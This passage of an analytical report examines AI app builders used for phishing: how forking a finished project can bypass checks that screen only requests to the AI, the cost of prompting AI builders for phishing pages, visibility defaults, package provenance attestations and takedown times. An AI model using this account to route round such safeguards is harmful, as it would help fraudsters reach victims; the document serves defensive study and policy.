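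If each attempt is equally likely to succeed, a fraudster would need about 2.6 attempts to get a working page at the average success rate of 39 per cent, or about 1.4 with Gemini. At 22 seconds and a fifth of a cent per attempt, getting a page with Gemini would cost less than a third of a cent and take about half a minute, which is less time than it would take to find a suitable project to fork.

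The calculation assumes that the fraudster can tell when a page works. In 41 per cent of the failures, the page accepted the form and responded normally but never saved the password. A beginner might not notice until after sending out thousands of messages. If a project has already been used to rob people, it has been shown to work, and that evidence is the main thing a fork offers someone who can't read code. Copying is still risky, because 14 of the 64 kits didn't work and a stranger's project may be rigged to send the stolen data to its maker, as some free phishing kits are.

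Criminals can still rely on ready-made tools for more complicated frauds, even when they could prompt an AI builder. The operators behind the 2025 puzzle pages on Lovable had an AI builder available but used Tycoon, the phishing service for hire. Ready-made tools remained in demand more than a year later. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes BlueKit, a kit that makes such tools available to more criminals. In that case, AI has become a selling point of the ready-made kit rather than a replacement for it.

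Attackers also adopted ARTEX, the published program for breaking into computer systems, within weeks of its release, even though they could have asked an AI to write something similar. The code isn't the only attraction of such tools, since a service like Tycoon also runs the servers. But these cases suggest that criminals prefer a tested tool when the job has many parts that must work together.

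Netcraft's Luke Wood argues that AI builders are a better deal than renting a kit, because a subscription costs money every month and leaves a payment trail for the police, while a free builder account does neither. This is a good argument against renting a kit but not against forking, since a fork on a free account also costs nothing and leaves no payment trail.

### When a check covers requests but not copies

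An AI builder that checks for abuse only when someone asks the AI to make something may never check a copy. Forking isn't a request to the AI, so someone can get a finished fraudulent project without passing the check that might have stopped them from generating it. The builder can close this gap by checking the project itself whenever someone forks or publishes it.

Lovable's daily scan should cover a fork once its owner publishes it, whatever the fork's history. There is no public account of which builders check a project again when someone copies it, or of a criminal forking a project because a builder had refused to make it.

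Forking a project can avoid the checks on new requests, which matters more as those checks improve. When a builder will make almost anything, as Lovable would in early 2025, a fraudster gains nothing by avoiding its checks. If a builder became very good at refusing to make new phishing pages but still let users fork old ones, forking would be the easiest way to get one.

### Copies are easier to match than fresh pages

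Forking also helps defenders, who can search for oddities that forks carry over from the original. If every fraudster asks the AI for a new page, the pages may have no shared oddities to search for.

KELA warns that operators can regenerate a page's code, which changes its digital fingerprint and makes both automatic matching and manual takedown harder. According to DeHarty, v0 also produces something different each time, but Hackread's *Hackers Exploit Vercel GenAI to Mass-Produce Convincing Phishing Sites* describes the versions as only slightly different. Small differences are enough to defeat an exact match, though perhaps not a looser one.

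PhishGen supports looser matching. For a given model and brand, on average 73 per cent of the AI pages fell into a single group that looked nearly identical, compared with 20 per cent of the real kits. Fresh pages can therefore differ in their code and still look the same to a visitor. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, because the researchers asked for the same four login pages hundreds of times, whereas the kits came from many criminals over nearly four years. There were also only six kits for PayPal.

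Matching pages by appearance can help find fakes but, like shared template code, it doesn't show who copied whom. Detection tools also need to improve. One existing tool that Ji and colleagues tested flagged 53 per cent of the kits but only 15.5 per cent of the AI pages.

KELA advises defenders to look for pages that are visually identical but send their contents to different addresses, which it treats as a sign of rapid AI production. Forks of a single page would look the same if each new owner had put in their own address. Leftover text is a better way to tell forks from newly generated pages. Netcraft confirmed that AI had made some fake cryptocurrency pages because they still contained the AI's own words, in some cases including a warning about phishing. A fork would normally inherit that text word for word, while a new page would have its own or none.

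If builders banned forking, some fraudsters would presumably prompt for new pages instead, and those pages would be harder to link to one another. A ban could therefore reduce copying but leave defenders with more work per page. That drawback is minor where forking adds a lot to what criminals can do, but it makes a ban hard to justify where forking adds almost nothing.

| Situation | What a fork adds for a fraudster | Main reason |
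|---|---|---|
| Simple login page, builder rarely refuses | Almost nothing | A new page takes seconds |
| Simple login page, builder refuses well | Something, until they find a laxer builder | The copy may not go through the same check |
| Beginner who can't tell whether a page works | A fair amount | The project may already have worked on victims |
| Fraud with many connected parts | Most | Testing the parts together is the hard work |

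The fake UPS page did more than a login form, but a few prompts could probably have produced something similar.

### The number that nobody has published

The most useful missing figure is the share of malicious apps that began as forks. If that share were 1 per cent, forking could hardly be a major source of abuse on app builders, but if it were 40 per cent, forking would deserve as much attention as users' prompts.

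Outsiders can collect AI-built apps in large numbers. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the Hamburg security company Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive, from December 2025 to September 2026. But Crissy Field was looking for apps that leak personal data, not for forks, and only the builders have reliable records of forks.

A builder could estimate the share of malicious apps that began as forks to within about five percentage points by taking a random sample of 400 that it had removed and looking up how each one started. It should sample apps that reached the public, because projects that a filter stopped at the first request would be mostly new ones and would make forking look rarer than it is. It would also have to separate forks of an operator's own project from forks of someone else's.

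The share would still overstate what forking adds, because some of the people who forked a malicious project would otherwise have asked the AI for one. A builder could get a better estimate by looking at users who asked for a phishing page and were refused. Some will have given up, and others will have reworded the request until it worked. If many instead forked a finished page, that would suggest copying gave them a page they hadn't been able to get by prompting.

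## Do private-by-default settings limit the spread?

A fraudster who can't get an AI builder to make a fake bank page can use someone else's, but only if they can find and open the project. If the project's maker doesn't change the settings, the builder's default visibility determines whether strangers can do that. Lovable's default went from public to private between 2025 and 2026, and the company has published enough to trace each step of the change.

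### How Lovable closed its projects

Lovable started with open projects because few people knew what it could make. It wanted newcomers to browse other people's work for ideas, as programmers do on GitHub, according to an April 2026 statement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*. Strangers could see a public project's code and chat.

In spring 2025, Lovable was still making these projects easier to reach. It reported in its changelog on 24 May that people could now view public projects without logging in, and on 4 June that it had sorted community projects into categories (Lovable, 2026). Eleven days later, Proofpoint first saw the fake UPS page, whose project any user could fork.

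The company then reversed course. Lovable gives these dates in its documentation:

| Date | Change | What strangers could still fork |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 November 2025 | Free projects were public by default, and only paying workspaces could change that | Any public project |
| 6 November 2025 | New projects on every plan opened only to the maker's workspace (their own account or team), and free users could close old projects | Older public projects |
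| December 2025 | Lovable changed the default in every workspace still set to public | Older public projects |
| 22 April 2026 | Lovable abolished public projects and closed the remaining ones | Projects whose makers turn on public remixing |

The first two changes affected only new projects. Older projects stayed public for another five and a half months unless their owners made them private.

According to Lovable's statement, free users could choose to make projects private from May 2025, six months earlier than in the documentation. The documentation is probably right, because the changelog doesn't mention this option in its May 2025 entries and lists private projects as new for free plans on 26 November. Proofpoint also wrote in August 2025 that only paying customers could make a project private. Lovable may have confused the option for free users with a change on 25 May 2025, when it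 stopped enterprise customers from making new projects public.

The date affects how to read the UPS case. If the documentation is right, an operator with a free account could close the project only by paying. If the statement is right, the operator could have closed it for free but did not. From November 2025, an operator who left the settings unchanged would have had a closed project in either case.

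### Where other builders stand

HeyBoss, a smaller AI app builder, still works much as Lovable did in mid-2025. According to HeyBoss' *What is the difference between public & private projects?*, every new project appears in a community feed where other users can find and fork it, and only paying subscribers can make a project private. The same page says no other user can open a private project, but HeyBoss' *What's the Difference Between Public and Private Projects?* says anyone with the direct link can.

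By contrast, Bolt, another builder, says owners can no longer open a project to everyone who has its link. Projects already open this way stay open until the owner closes them, and the owner can't reopen them. Taskade, a workplace tool that also builds apps, made new apps "Secret" by default in January 2026. A maker who wants others to clone an app must turn on a separate setting, according to Taskade's *January 28, 2026* (2026).

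Replit and v0 both keep new projects private by default. Replit has no site-wide public listing of source code, but public v0 chats may appear in galleries.

A DeepSite site has the same visibility as the Hugging Face Space that hosts it. The Space can be private, and one user described keeping their site in a private Space in *Deepsite Page not found error*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum. But a private Space also shuts out visitors, which makes it useless for phishing.

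| Builder | Default for a new project | When a stranger can fork it | Does privacy cost money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Maker's workspace only | If the maker turns on public remixing | No, though hiding it from colleagues does |
| Replit | People with access only | If the owner gives them access | Apparently not |
| v0 | Private | If the maker shares the link or makes the chat public | No |
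| Bolt | Owner, team and invited people | If invited, or if an old open link still works | Apparently not |
| HeyBoss | Public and listed in a feed | Unless a paying maker sets it to private | Yes |
| DeepSite | Depends on the Space | If the Space is public | Yes, if the site is to stay open to visitors |

One argument for charging for privacy is that a fraudster on HeyBoss must either leave the project in a feed where moderators can see it, or pay and leave the kind of payment trail that Netcraft's Luke Wood says free accounts avoid. But charging also leaves honest free users' work open, and fraudsters can move to a builder where privacy is free.

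### What a default can and can't reach

A private default makes a project harder to find and stops strangers from forking it with a button, but it doesn't affect the published app. If the UPS project had been private, the nearly 3,500 emails would still have led to the same page with a form for card details.

In May 2026, after Lovable had made its last public projects private, the security company Red Access reported phishing sites made with Lovable that imitated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's. Lovable told Axios that it had started reviewing and removing them (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*). Fraudsters may have built some of these sites before the change, but making the projects private hadn't taken the sites offline.

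The effect also depends on who is copying. A private default hinders a stranger who wants to turn a fake library page into a fake swimming pool page, because they need access to the project. It also hinders someone who wants to turn an honest bakery's order form into a fraud, although they can still start from a public template. It doesn't affect an operator who forks their own project forty times, because owners can always copy their own work.

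The rigged quiz app is harder to stop with private defaults because its maker wants teachers to copy it and will turn on remixing. Someone who gives away a rigged phishing page will do the same.

Defaults have a large effect on ordinary decisions. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. As a rough guide, if half of people choose an option when they have to ask for it, about three-quarters end up with it when it is already selected. Results varied widely, and two studies found the opposite effect.

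Those studies weren't about criminals, but defaults should matter most to people who don't care much about the choice. A fraudster who only wants card numbers has little reason to care whether a stranger can fork the page, and the UPS operator, whose project had "harvester" in its name, doesn't seem to have cared. Such people will probably leave a private default alone, just as they left a public one. Lovable also did more than change a default. According to its documentation, free users previously had no choice, and since April 2026 nobody can make a project fully public.

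Private-by-default settings may do little to reduce fraud even if they prevent most forks. Suppose a builder with open projects hosts 1,000 malicious apps, and 1 per cent of them began as forks of a stranger's project. If making projects private prevents three-quarters of those forks, and half of the fraudsters it stops ask the AI to build a page instead, there will be about four fewer malicious apps. If 40 per cent began as forks of a stranger's project, there will be 150 fewer. These inputs are guesses, but the benefit depends heavily on how common forking was to begin with.

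### How to tell whether Lovable's change worked

Security companies' counts of malicious sites can't show whether private defaults limit the spread. They don't separate forks from new pages, so a rise in new pages made from prompts could hide a fall in copying. One of the two series Wood described also ends in October 2025, the month before Lovable changed its default.

Lovable could use its own records to test whether the private default limits the spread. It could take separate random samples of malicious apps that free users made in the months before and after 6 November 2025, then check whether each app began as a fork of a project belonging to an unconnected account. If the default mattered, the share of malicious apps that began this way should have fallen.

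The sample size needed depends on how common these forks were. With 400 apps from each period, a fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Lovable would need about 2,300 from each period to reliably detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead. Lovable had added checks on requests that July, and its safety team may have been getting faster at removing projects, which would leave less time for anyone to fork them. Either could change the share of forks even if the new default had no effect. Older projects would also have had longer to collect forks, so Lovable should count only forks made within, say, 30 days of a project's creation. A builder that kept its public default over the same months would make a useful comparison, if it shared its figures.

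The closure on 22 April 2026 is a cleaner test, because every remaining public project closed at about the same time. If strangers had been forking old malicious projects, the number of those forks should have dropped abruptly. But by then Lovable had been in the news for two days because strangers could read private chats, and some owners may already have closed their projects.

The test would also need to track the people who had been forking malicious projects. If they started asking the AI for similar pages instead, the private default would have reduced copying without protecting anyone.

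### What openness cost ordinary users

In April 2026, a security researcher who goes by weezerOSINT on X said that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' source code, database passwords, chats with the AI and customer data, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

Lovable first replied that it had not suffered a data breach and that its explanation of "public" had been unclear. It later said it had blocked outside access to the chats of public projects, then accidentally restored it in February while reorganising permissions. Researchers reported the problem through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for other businesses. HackerOne's staff closed the reports because they thought strangers were supposed to be able to see the chats. One researcher said the first report was filed on 3 March, 48 days before the problem became public.

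The researcher also tested two projects by the same developer. One, created in April 2026, was inaccessible. The other was older, and its full source code was open even though the developer had edited it ten days earlier. The researcher concluded that Lovable had fixed the problem for new projects and left old ones exposed. A simpler explanation is that the new project had started out private and the old one was still public, since Lovable said that showing the code of public projects was intentional. Either way, the new default did not protect the owner of the older project.

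An open chat can be worse for honest users than a fork. A fork leaves out the values of stored secrets, but people paste passwords, error messages and business plans into chats, and a stranger who opens the chat can read them all.

Red Access surveyed a different kind of openness. It found about 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and said about 5,000 of them, or 1.3 per cent, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and a health company's list of active clinical trials in Britain. Red Access also found summaries of conversations between doctors and patients at a hospital.

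Many of the 380,000 were presumably websites that their makers wanted people to visit, so the 1.3 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often people expose private data by mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said public apps were expected to be accessible on the internet. Base44 said the owners of two of the supposedly exposed apps had deliberately made them public, and that Red Access had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to check the rest.

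Most of these exposures seem to have come from published apps rather than open projects. Red Access's researchers said that some tools made apps public unless users changed the setting. Making projects private by default would have done little for the hospital, but making published apps private by default might have kept its patients' conversations off the open web. The app default would hardly slow a fraudster, who would change it straight away so that victims could reach the page.

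### What closing costs

The first drawback of private defaults is that people learn less from each other. Lovable originally made projects public so that beginners could see what others had built and the prompts they had used. Now a stranger can copy a project only if its maker allows it, and the copy doesn't include the chat history.

Scratch users have had the same argument about their own projects. In the forum thread *Remixing Options*, BattleCatsBasics (2021) suggested letting makers limit who could remix a project or look inside it. Another user objected that sharing is one of Scratch's most important ideas.

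Private defaults on an AI builder probably prevent little useful sharing. Lovable still has a gallery of templates that anyone can fork, and makers who want to share a project can turn on remixing. Even on Scratch, where every shared project is open, 93 per cent of the projects in Hill and Monroy-Hernández's study had no forks after a year. That figure leaves out people who learned something by looking inside a project without copying it, and closed projects prevent that kind of learning too.

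Private-by-default settings also make abuse harder to investigate. Netcraft could read users' requests on Same only because the projects were public, and a request to send login details to Discord is much better evidence of intent than a copied login page. Proofpoint could warn that others might reuse the UPS project because it found that the project was open to any user.

If the same UPS page appeared on Lovable today, an investigator would normally see only what a victim's browser receives, not the code that runs on the server. If the fraudster had turned on remixing, the investigator would see a preview but would have to copy the project to read its code. Lovable would then need to exclude investigators' copies when counting how often fraudsters fork malicious projects.

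Lovable can still see private projects, so it could show an investigator the source of a malicious one on request. This is better than leaving every project open, because it helps the investigator without helping the next fraudster. But it requires outsiders to work with companies like Lovable, and that cooperation went badly in the spring of 2026. HackerOne closed valid reports about Lovable without passing them on, and Lovable and Base44 both said that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses they needed to act.

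## Can provenance records trace a harmful copy to its source?

An investigator who finds a fake swimming pool payment page will want to know which tool made it, which project its owner copied, and who is responsible. Each answer comes from a different kind of record, and the records are easy to confuse. For example, two pages with a Lovable badge were made with the same tool, but their makers may not know of each other.

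### Badges and fork labels

A badge identifies a tool or a host. Pages made with DeepSite can carry the words "Made with DeepSite" and a Remix link for copying the page, as on DeepSite's *Create Beautiful Websites With AI*. The badge doesn't show whether the page is itself a copy. Aikido's count of DeepSite phishing pages, which Ahmed reported, doesn't show which pages were copies either.

Badges are also easy to remove. Lovable still lets paying customers remove its badge. Mocha, another AI app builder, leaves its badge off new apps on paid plans, though an app made on the free plan keeps the badge after an upgrade until the owner turns it off. A fraudster who pays to remove a badge leaves a payment record with the builder, which gives investigators a private clue in place of the public one.

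The badge of the web host Netlify looks the same on every project and doesn't include any information about the owner. People can also upload existing sites there, so the badge doesn't show which tool made the page.

Fork labels are more useful because they name a parent project. For example, *deepsite1* is a Hugging Face Space that a user copied from the DeepSite builder, and it shows "Duplicated from" and the original's name at the top. The copy also includes the original's history of 72 changes, the latest of which was made by DeepSite's developer. Someone who read only the history could blame that developer for whatever the new owner did next.

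The Hugging Face page for *HuggingMes* shows the parent project, the account that owns the copy, and an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, credited with helping to write the latest change. The original developer made that change, so the person who copied the project may not have used AI.

A project without a "Duplicated from" label can still be a copy. Hugging Face's *test-duplication* has no such label at the top, but the notes beside its files record that they came from another project, so a count of copies based on labels would miss it.

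A bigger gap is that GitHub doesn't label plain re-uploads as forks. The operators Apiiro tracked made both kinds of copy, and the copies they uploaded by hand outlasted most of the labelled forks.

These labels work best when the copier has nothing to hide. A teacher who forks a rigged quiz app has no reason to remove the link to its maker, so the label could lead an investigator to the person responsible, but the swimming pool fraudster would want to remove it.

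### How npm and PyPI record a package's origin

Package registries have a stronger kind of record. npm introduced provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how someone built a package, in 2023, and PyPI followed in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). The process on npm, as described in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023), goes like this:

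1. The developer builds the package on an online service such as GitHub Actions, not on a laptop. The service gives the build job a token, a short-lived digital identity card that shows which repository and build instructions it is using.
2. The job creates a key that it will use once, and sends a request with the token to Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to that job.
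3. The job signs a statement containing the package's digital fingerprint, the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build instructions. It then deletes the key.
4. The signed statement goes into a public log, which makes later tampering detectable.
5. npm checks the signature and the identity behind it before accepting the package, and then displays a badge on the package's page.
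6. A developer who installs the package can run a command to check the attestation again.

Developers have no long-lived signing key for a thief to steal. The last step is optional, however, and anyone who skips it relies on npm's own check.

PyPI's version also ties each file to a repository, a set of build instructions and an exact version of the code. PyPI (2024) rejects any attestation it can't verify, because many of the signatures it used to accept could not be verified. It publishes the attestations for installation tools to read, and projects that publish through GitHub Actions in the recommended way create them automatically.

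Estimates of how many packages have attestations differ widely. PyPI (2025) counted uploads, while *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) counted packages in npm, PyPI and two other registries. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled only packages with at least four releases since April 2024.

| Counted by | What was counted | Share with an attestation |
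|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Uploads to PyPI during 2025 | 17% |
| Solarin and colleagues | Latest version of each package in four registries, 2026 | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Santos-Grueiro | Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% |

The figures are compatible because busy projects publish more often and are more likely to have adopted attestations. A developer who installs only popular packages will often see attestations, but an investigator looking at an obscure package usually won't find one, so can't treat its absence as suspicious.

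### Malware with a valid attestation

npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that an attestation "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". Attackers demonstrated this repeatedly in 2026.

In the TanStack attack of 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages, all with valid attestations. SLSA (2026), the project behind the attestation format npm uses, explains that the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's genuine release process. The attestations therefore listed the correct repository and build instructions, and a user who checked for those would have accepted the malware.

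SLSA argues that a build service that fully isolated each build from the others would have blocked this attack, but npm's attestations don't require that isolation. Monitoring could also have exposed the attack within minutes by flagging build runs that published a package but ended in failure, as both of the runs that published malware did.

The Red Hat attack three weeks later also produced valid attestations because, as Unit 42 notes, Red Hat's own release process built the infected packages. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, all with valid attestations, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The following month, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised package with a valid attestation, as Mascellino reports in *Attackers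 Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026).

Attackers seem to publish only a small minority of malicious versions of existing npm packages through a project's own trusted publisher, a build process that the project has registered with npm as allowed to release its packages. Santos-Grueiro examined security advisories about attacks on existing npm packages from April 2023 to September 2026, which covered 4,229 malicious versions. Attackers had published 119 of them, or about 3 per cent, this way. Those versions came from 46 packages, which is probably an undercount, since the TanStack and Red Hat attacks alone hit at least 74 packages and the study left out packages with short histories.

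The registration can also fail. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom Security found a flaw in npm's trusted publishing that exposed more than 1,500 packages. The figure is for packages at risk, whether or not anyone attacked them.

One remedy SLSA suggests is for independent parties to rebuild the package from its public source and compare the results. This would have exposed the TanStack malware, which wasn't in the source the attestations pointed to. It probably wouldn't have exposed the Red Hat malware, because the attacker had put it in the repository, so a faithful rebuild would have included it.

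### What an attestation can and can't trace

Attestations are more useful for reconstructing an attack than for preventing one. In 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular package on PyPI. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, credits trusted publishing and attestations with letting responders audit the attack during and after it. Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction shows that two of the malicious versions came through the project's own release process, while two later ones came from someone using a stolen publishing token that the project hadn't cancelled. These were separate security failures, so fixing only the release process would have left the stolen token usable.

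That case also suggests treating a sudden loss of attestations as a warning. Since November 2025, pnpm, a tool for installing npm packages, has had an optional setting that rejects a release if an earlier one had better evidence of its origin. Santos-Grueiro found that this check would flag at most 12 per cent of the malicious versions in the advisories, because most of the attacked packages had never had attestations.

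The setting also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. One legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of those failures. A builder that flagged every project without a lineage label would wrongly flag legitimate projects on a larger scale, since most of them aren't forks and would have no label.

Attestations don't reveal who is responsible either. In March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, through its lead maintainer's hijacked account. npm's records list the same account for one of these versions and for a genuine release in the same series. The only difference Santos-Grueiro found was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed but could have left alone. Santos-Grueiro identified or inferred the publishing account for 21 malicious npm releases,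 and each account had published that package before.

The main weakness of provenance records for tracing copies is that they only go back to the repository a package was built from. If a developer pastes someone else's malware into a new repository and builds a package from it, the attestation correctly identifies the new repository but contains nothing about the earlier author. OX Security recognised the first Shai-Hulud clone by comparing its code with the published worm, and an attestation couldn't have replaced that comparison.

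The link to the repository can also break. npm supports attestations only for public packages with public source code, and GitHub (2023) explains that npm shows an error if the repository later disappears or becomes private. The signed statement stays in the public log, but outsiders can no longer see the code it refers to.

### Finding a source without a label

When a project has no label or attestation, investigators can infer its origin by comparing files. Solarin and colleagues measured how well this works for a fairly easy question, whether a package came from the repository linked on its own page. Their program found the repository, guessed which version of the code the developer had used, rebuilt the package and compared the result with the original. It accepted small differences that don't affect how the package runs, such as file dates or documentation.

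The program could make a comparison for about half of the npm and PyPI packages without attestations. Of these, 53 per cent matched on npm and 65 per cent on PyPI, so overall it confirmed the source of roughly 27 per cent of the npm packages and 32 per cent of the PyPI packages. These figures exclude packages with no valid link to a public repository, which make up between 15 and 42 per cent of packages across the four registries.

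Most of the failures had innocent causes. In a closer study of packages that didn't match exactly, 61 per cent of the causes were different versions of the build tools, or files that the release process had created or changed. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

Attestations helped only slightly on npm. Packages with attestations were matched to their source much more often than packages without them, but when Solarin and colleagues ignored the attestations and guessed the source of the same packages, the success rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that adopt attestations mostly have tidier release habits, which make their packages easier to trace anyway.

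Finding which project a fraudster copied is harder, because the fraudster won't link to it. The best measured error rate still comes from Merlo and colleagues' family tree of phishing kits, whose method got 73 per cent of the links right in a WordPress test. If each link independently had that chance of being right, the links in a three-link trail would all be right about 39 per cent of the time. The method mostly confuses near-identical versions, so it may still identify the right family when it gets the order wrong.

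When copies are rare, even an accurate tool can flag mostly innocent projects. Suppose an investigator looked for copies of one fake bank page among the 159,041 Lovable projects that Crissy Field collected, using a tool that wrongly matched one innocent project in a thousand. The tool would flag about 159 innocent projects. If there were 20 real copies and the tool found them all, only about one in nine flagged projects would be a copy. Lovable's shared starter template could make false matches more common.

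Similarity also doesn't show which of two projects came first. Builders let people copy unpublished projects, so a fork can go online before the original. An outsider would then see the copy first and might mistake it for the source. The builder's own record of the fork would show which project was copied.

### What a builder could record

An AI app builder handles forking itself, so it can record each copy when a user makes it, without asking them to sign anything. The record would need to include the parent project, the account that made the fork, the time, and a fingerprint or saved version of the code as forked.

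The saved version would show whether the new owner had received a finished fraud, like the man with the swimming pool page, or added the deception later, like the false baker. The time of the fork matters because later changes to a Lovable project don't reach its forks. If a teacher forked the quiz app in May and in June its maker added the code that steals pupils' names, the teacher's copy is clean.

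The account helps to separate one operator with forty forks from forty strangers, though, as on npm, it may be a hijacked one.

Some of these records already exist. There doesn't seem to be a public proposal from any builder for the others.

| Record | Status | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Link from a fork to its parent | In use on Replit, Hugging Face and GitHub, with gaps | Anyone who can open the fork |
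| Signed record of a package's origin | In use on npm and PyPI, but most packages lack one | Anyone |
| Builder's internal log of forks, accounts and times | Very likely exists in some form, unpublished | The builder's staff |
| Saved code from the moment of forking | Possible; Replit and Hugging Face keep some earlier versions | The fork's owner and the builder |
| Lineage that investigators can request | Possible addition | Investigators with a specific case |
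| Lineage that follows a project to another builder | Possible addition, and the hardest | Depends on an agreement between builders |

If Lovable had a complete log in June 2025, it could have looked up whether the fake UPS page was a fork and whether anyone had forked it. A builder that trusts its own log can search it without new cryptography. Signatures would matter if outsiders had to rely on the log without trusting the builder.

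The strongest argument for public lineage is that outsiders could check it themselves, as they can on GitHub, without waiting for a company to reply. It would also let users see, before they type in a password, that an app descends from a project with a bad history.

Public fork records could compromise privacy, because most forks are innocent and some are sensitive. Someone who forks a divorce planner or a form for an HIV clinic may not want strangers to know, and a teacher who copied the rigged quiz app could be publicly linked to a known attacker. A public label could also reveal that a private parent project exists. A permanent log would make such disclosures hard to undo. npm asks publishers to read a notice about the public log's immutable record before they use attestations. That is reasonable for people who have chosen to publish open code, but much less so for someone trying out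 an idea in a private project.

An app builder could withhold its full record of which projects were copied from which and only answer requests about specific malicious apps. Investigators would learn that two fake pages were copied from the same project, and roughly when each owner copied it, without seeing the names of innocent people who had forked it. The builder should report every step in the chain, not just the oldest ancestor, because a fraud that began as a popular gallery template would share that ancestor with thousands of honest sites.

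A drawback of this arrangement is that everyone depends on the builder to keep good records and respond to questions. Lovable missed warnings in spring 2026, which gives reason to doubt that builders will always do so. Builders could reduce the problem by regularly publishing the share of malicious apps that began as forks, without naming anyone.

Even a complete log covers only copies made within one builder. If someone downloads a project from one builder and uploads it to another, the second builder's log won't show where it came from. The two companies could compare fingerprints of known malicious projects, but only unaltered copies would match.

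## What does a takedown achieve once copies exist?

A takedown, in which a host removes or disables something it hosts, can protect people from one page while leaving copies of it online. A builder can switch off a fake bank page within minutes of deciding to, but if strangers have already forked the project behind it, their copies belong to them and keep working.

### From a report to a removal

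Most takedowns follow the same course. The page is detected, perhaps by a security company, the bank whose logo is on it or the host's own scanner. An outsider who finds it reports its address to the host. The host's staff or software decide whether the page breaks the rules. If it does, the host removes it, tells the owner and considers any appeal.

Hosts differ in whether they switch off the published app, which protects victims, or delete the project, which stops further forks. Lovable removed the fake UPS project and, in the same week, a cluster of phishing sites with hundreds of domains. But Proofpoint didn't report whether Lovable also removed the projects behind those domains, or whether anyone looked for forks of the UPS project.

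Aikido reported the DeepSite pages on 16 October 2026, and all were paused or offline by 29 October, according to *Reputation Radar #22*. Pausing a Hugging Face Space stops the app from running, which protects victims, but people can still copy its files if the Space stays public.

Each step before removal gives other users more time to fork the project. Proofpoint first saw the UPS page on 15 June 2025 and published its report in August, so the project may have been open for a few days or for about two months.

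### How long do fake pages last?

Researchers have timed phishing pages in different ways, and the results are easy to misread. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked victims' visits to about 400,000 phishing addresses, using a large financial company's records from October 2018 to September 2019. The company could see these visits because many fake pages load a logo or script from the real company's website.

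On average, 21 hours passed between an attack's first and last victims. Security companies and other defenders detected the attack about nine hours in, and browser warnings took another seven hours to peak. A page can stay online after its last visitor, so the 21 hours doesn't measure how long pages were up.

About 62 per cent of the visits came before detection, so even if hosts had removed every page as soon as someone detected it, they would have prevented at most the other 38 per cent.

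In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) took 286,237 phishing addresses from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and checked each one every half-hour until it stopped responding. Half stopped responding within about five and a half hours, but the average was 54 hours because a minority lasted for weeks. Fake pages for delivery companies disappeared fastest. The median for pages imitating USPS, the US postal service, was under two hours, compared with nearly nine for Facebook.

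| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oest and colleagues | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | 21 hours on average |
| Lee and colleagues | Address enters the APWG feed | Page stops responding | 5.5 hours (median), 54 hours (average) |
| DeepSite pages | Aikido's report | All paused or offline | At most 13 days |
| Lovable phishing cluster | Proofpoint's report | Lovable takes it down | Within the week |

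Hugging Face may not have been as slow as it looks in this table, because 29 October is the date by which all 42 pages had gone, and many may have gone much earlier.

The time a page takes to disappear isn't always the time a host takes to remove it. In 67 per cent of Lee's cases, the page disappeared because its web address no longer led anywhere, which can happen when a domain company suspends the address or the operator abandons it. About 3 per cent of the pages came back after failing three checks in a row.

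In Oest's data, the largest 10 per cent of attacks drew 89 per cent of the victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months. A host could remove the typical page within hours and still leave most victims unprotected if it missed a few of the largest attacks. Browser warnings don't make up for missed takedowns. Google Safe Browsing, the list of dangerous sites behind the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, caught only 18 per cent of the addresses in Lee's study.

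If the man with the swimming pool page publishes his fork of the library page and the host has to discover the fraud anew, he may have nine hours to defraud visitors, as the library fraudster did. If the host already knows the library page is a fraud and recognises the copy when he publishes it, the host can stop the attack before the first visit. Tracking forks could therefore protect the 62 per cent of visitors who arrive before detection, too early for even an instant takedown to help them.

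### Packages that outlive their removal

Package registries seem to remove malware quickly. Zhou and colleagues found that most malicious releases had at most one download, which they credited to fast detection, though some may have been packages that nobody wanted. A minority had roughly 10 to 40 downloads, and a handful had millions because they were infected versions of already popular packages.

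But an operator can change a removed package and release it again. In Zhou's groups of related packages, the name changed from one release to the next about 99 per cent of the time. After a removal, such an operator needs a few minutes and a new name, and the registry has to find the malware again.

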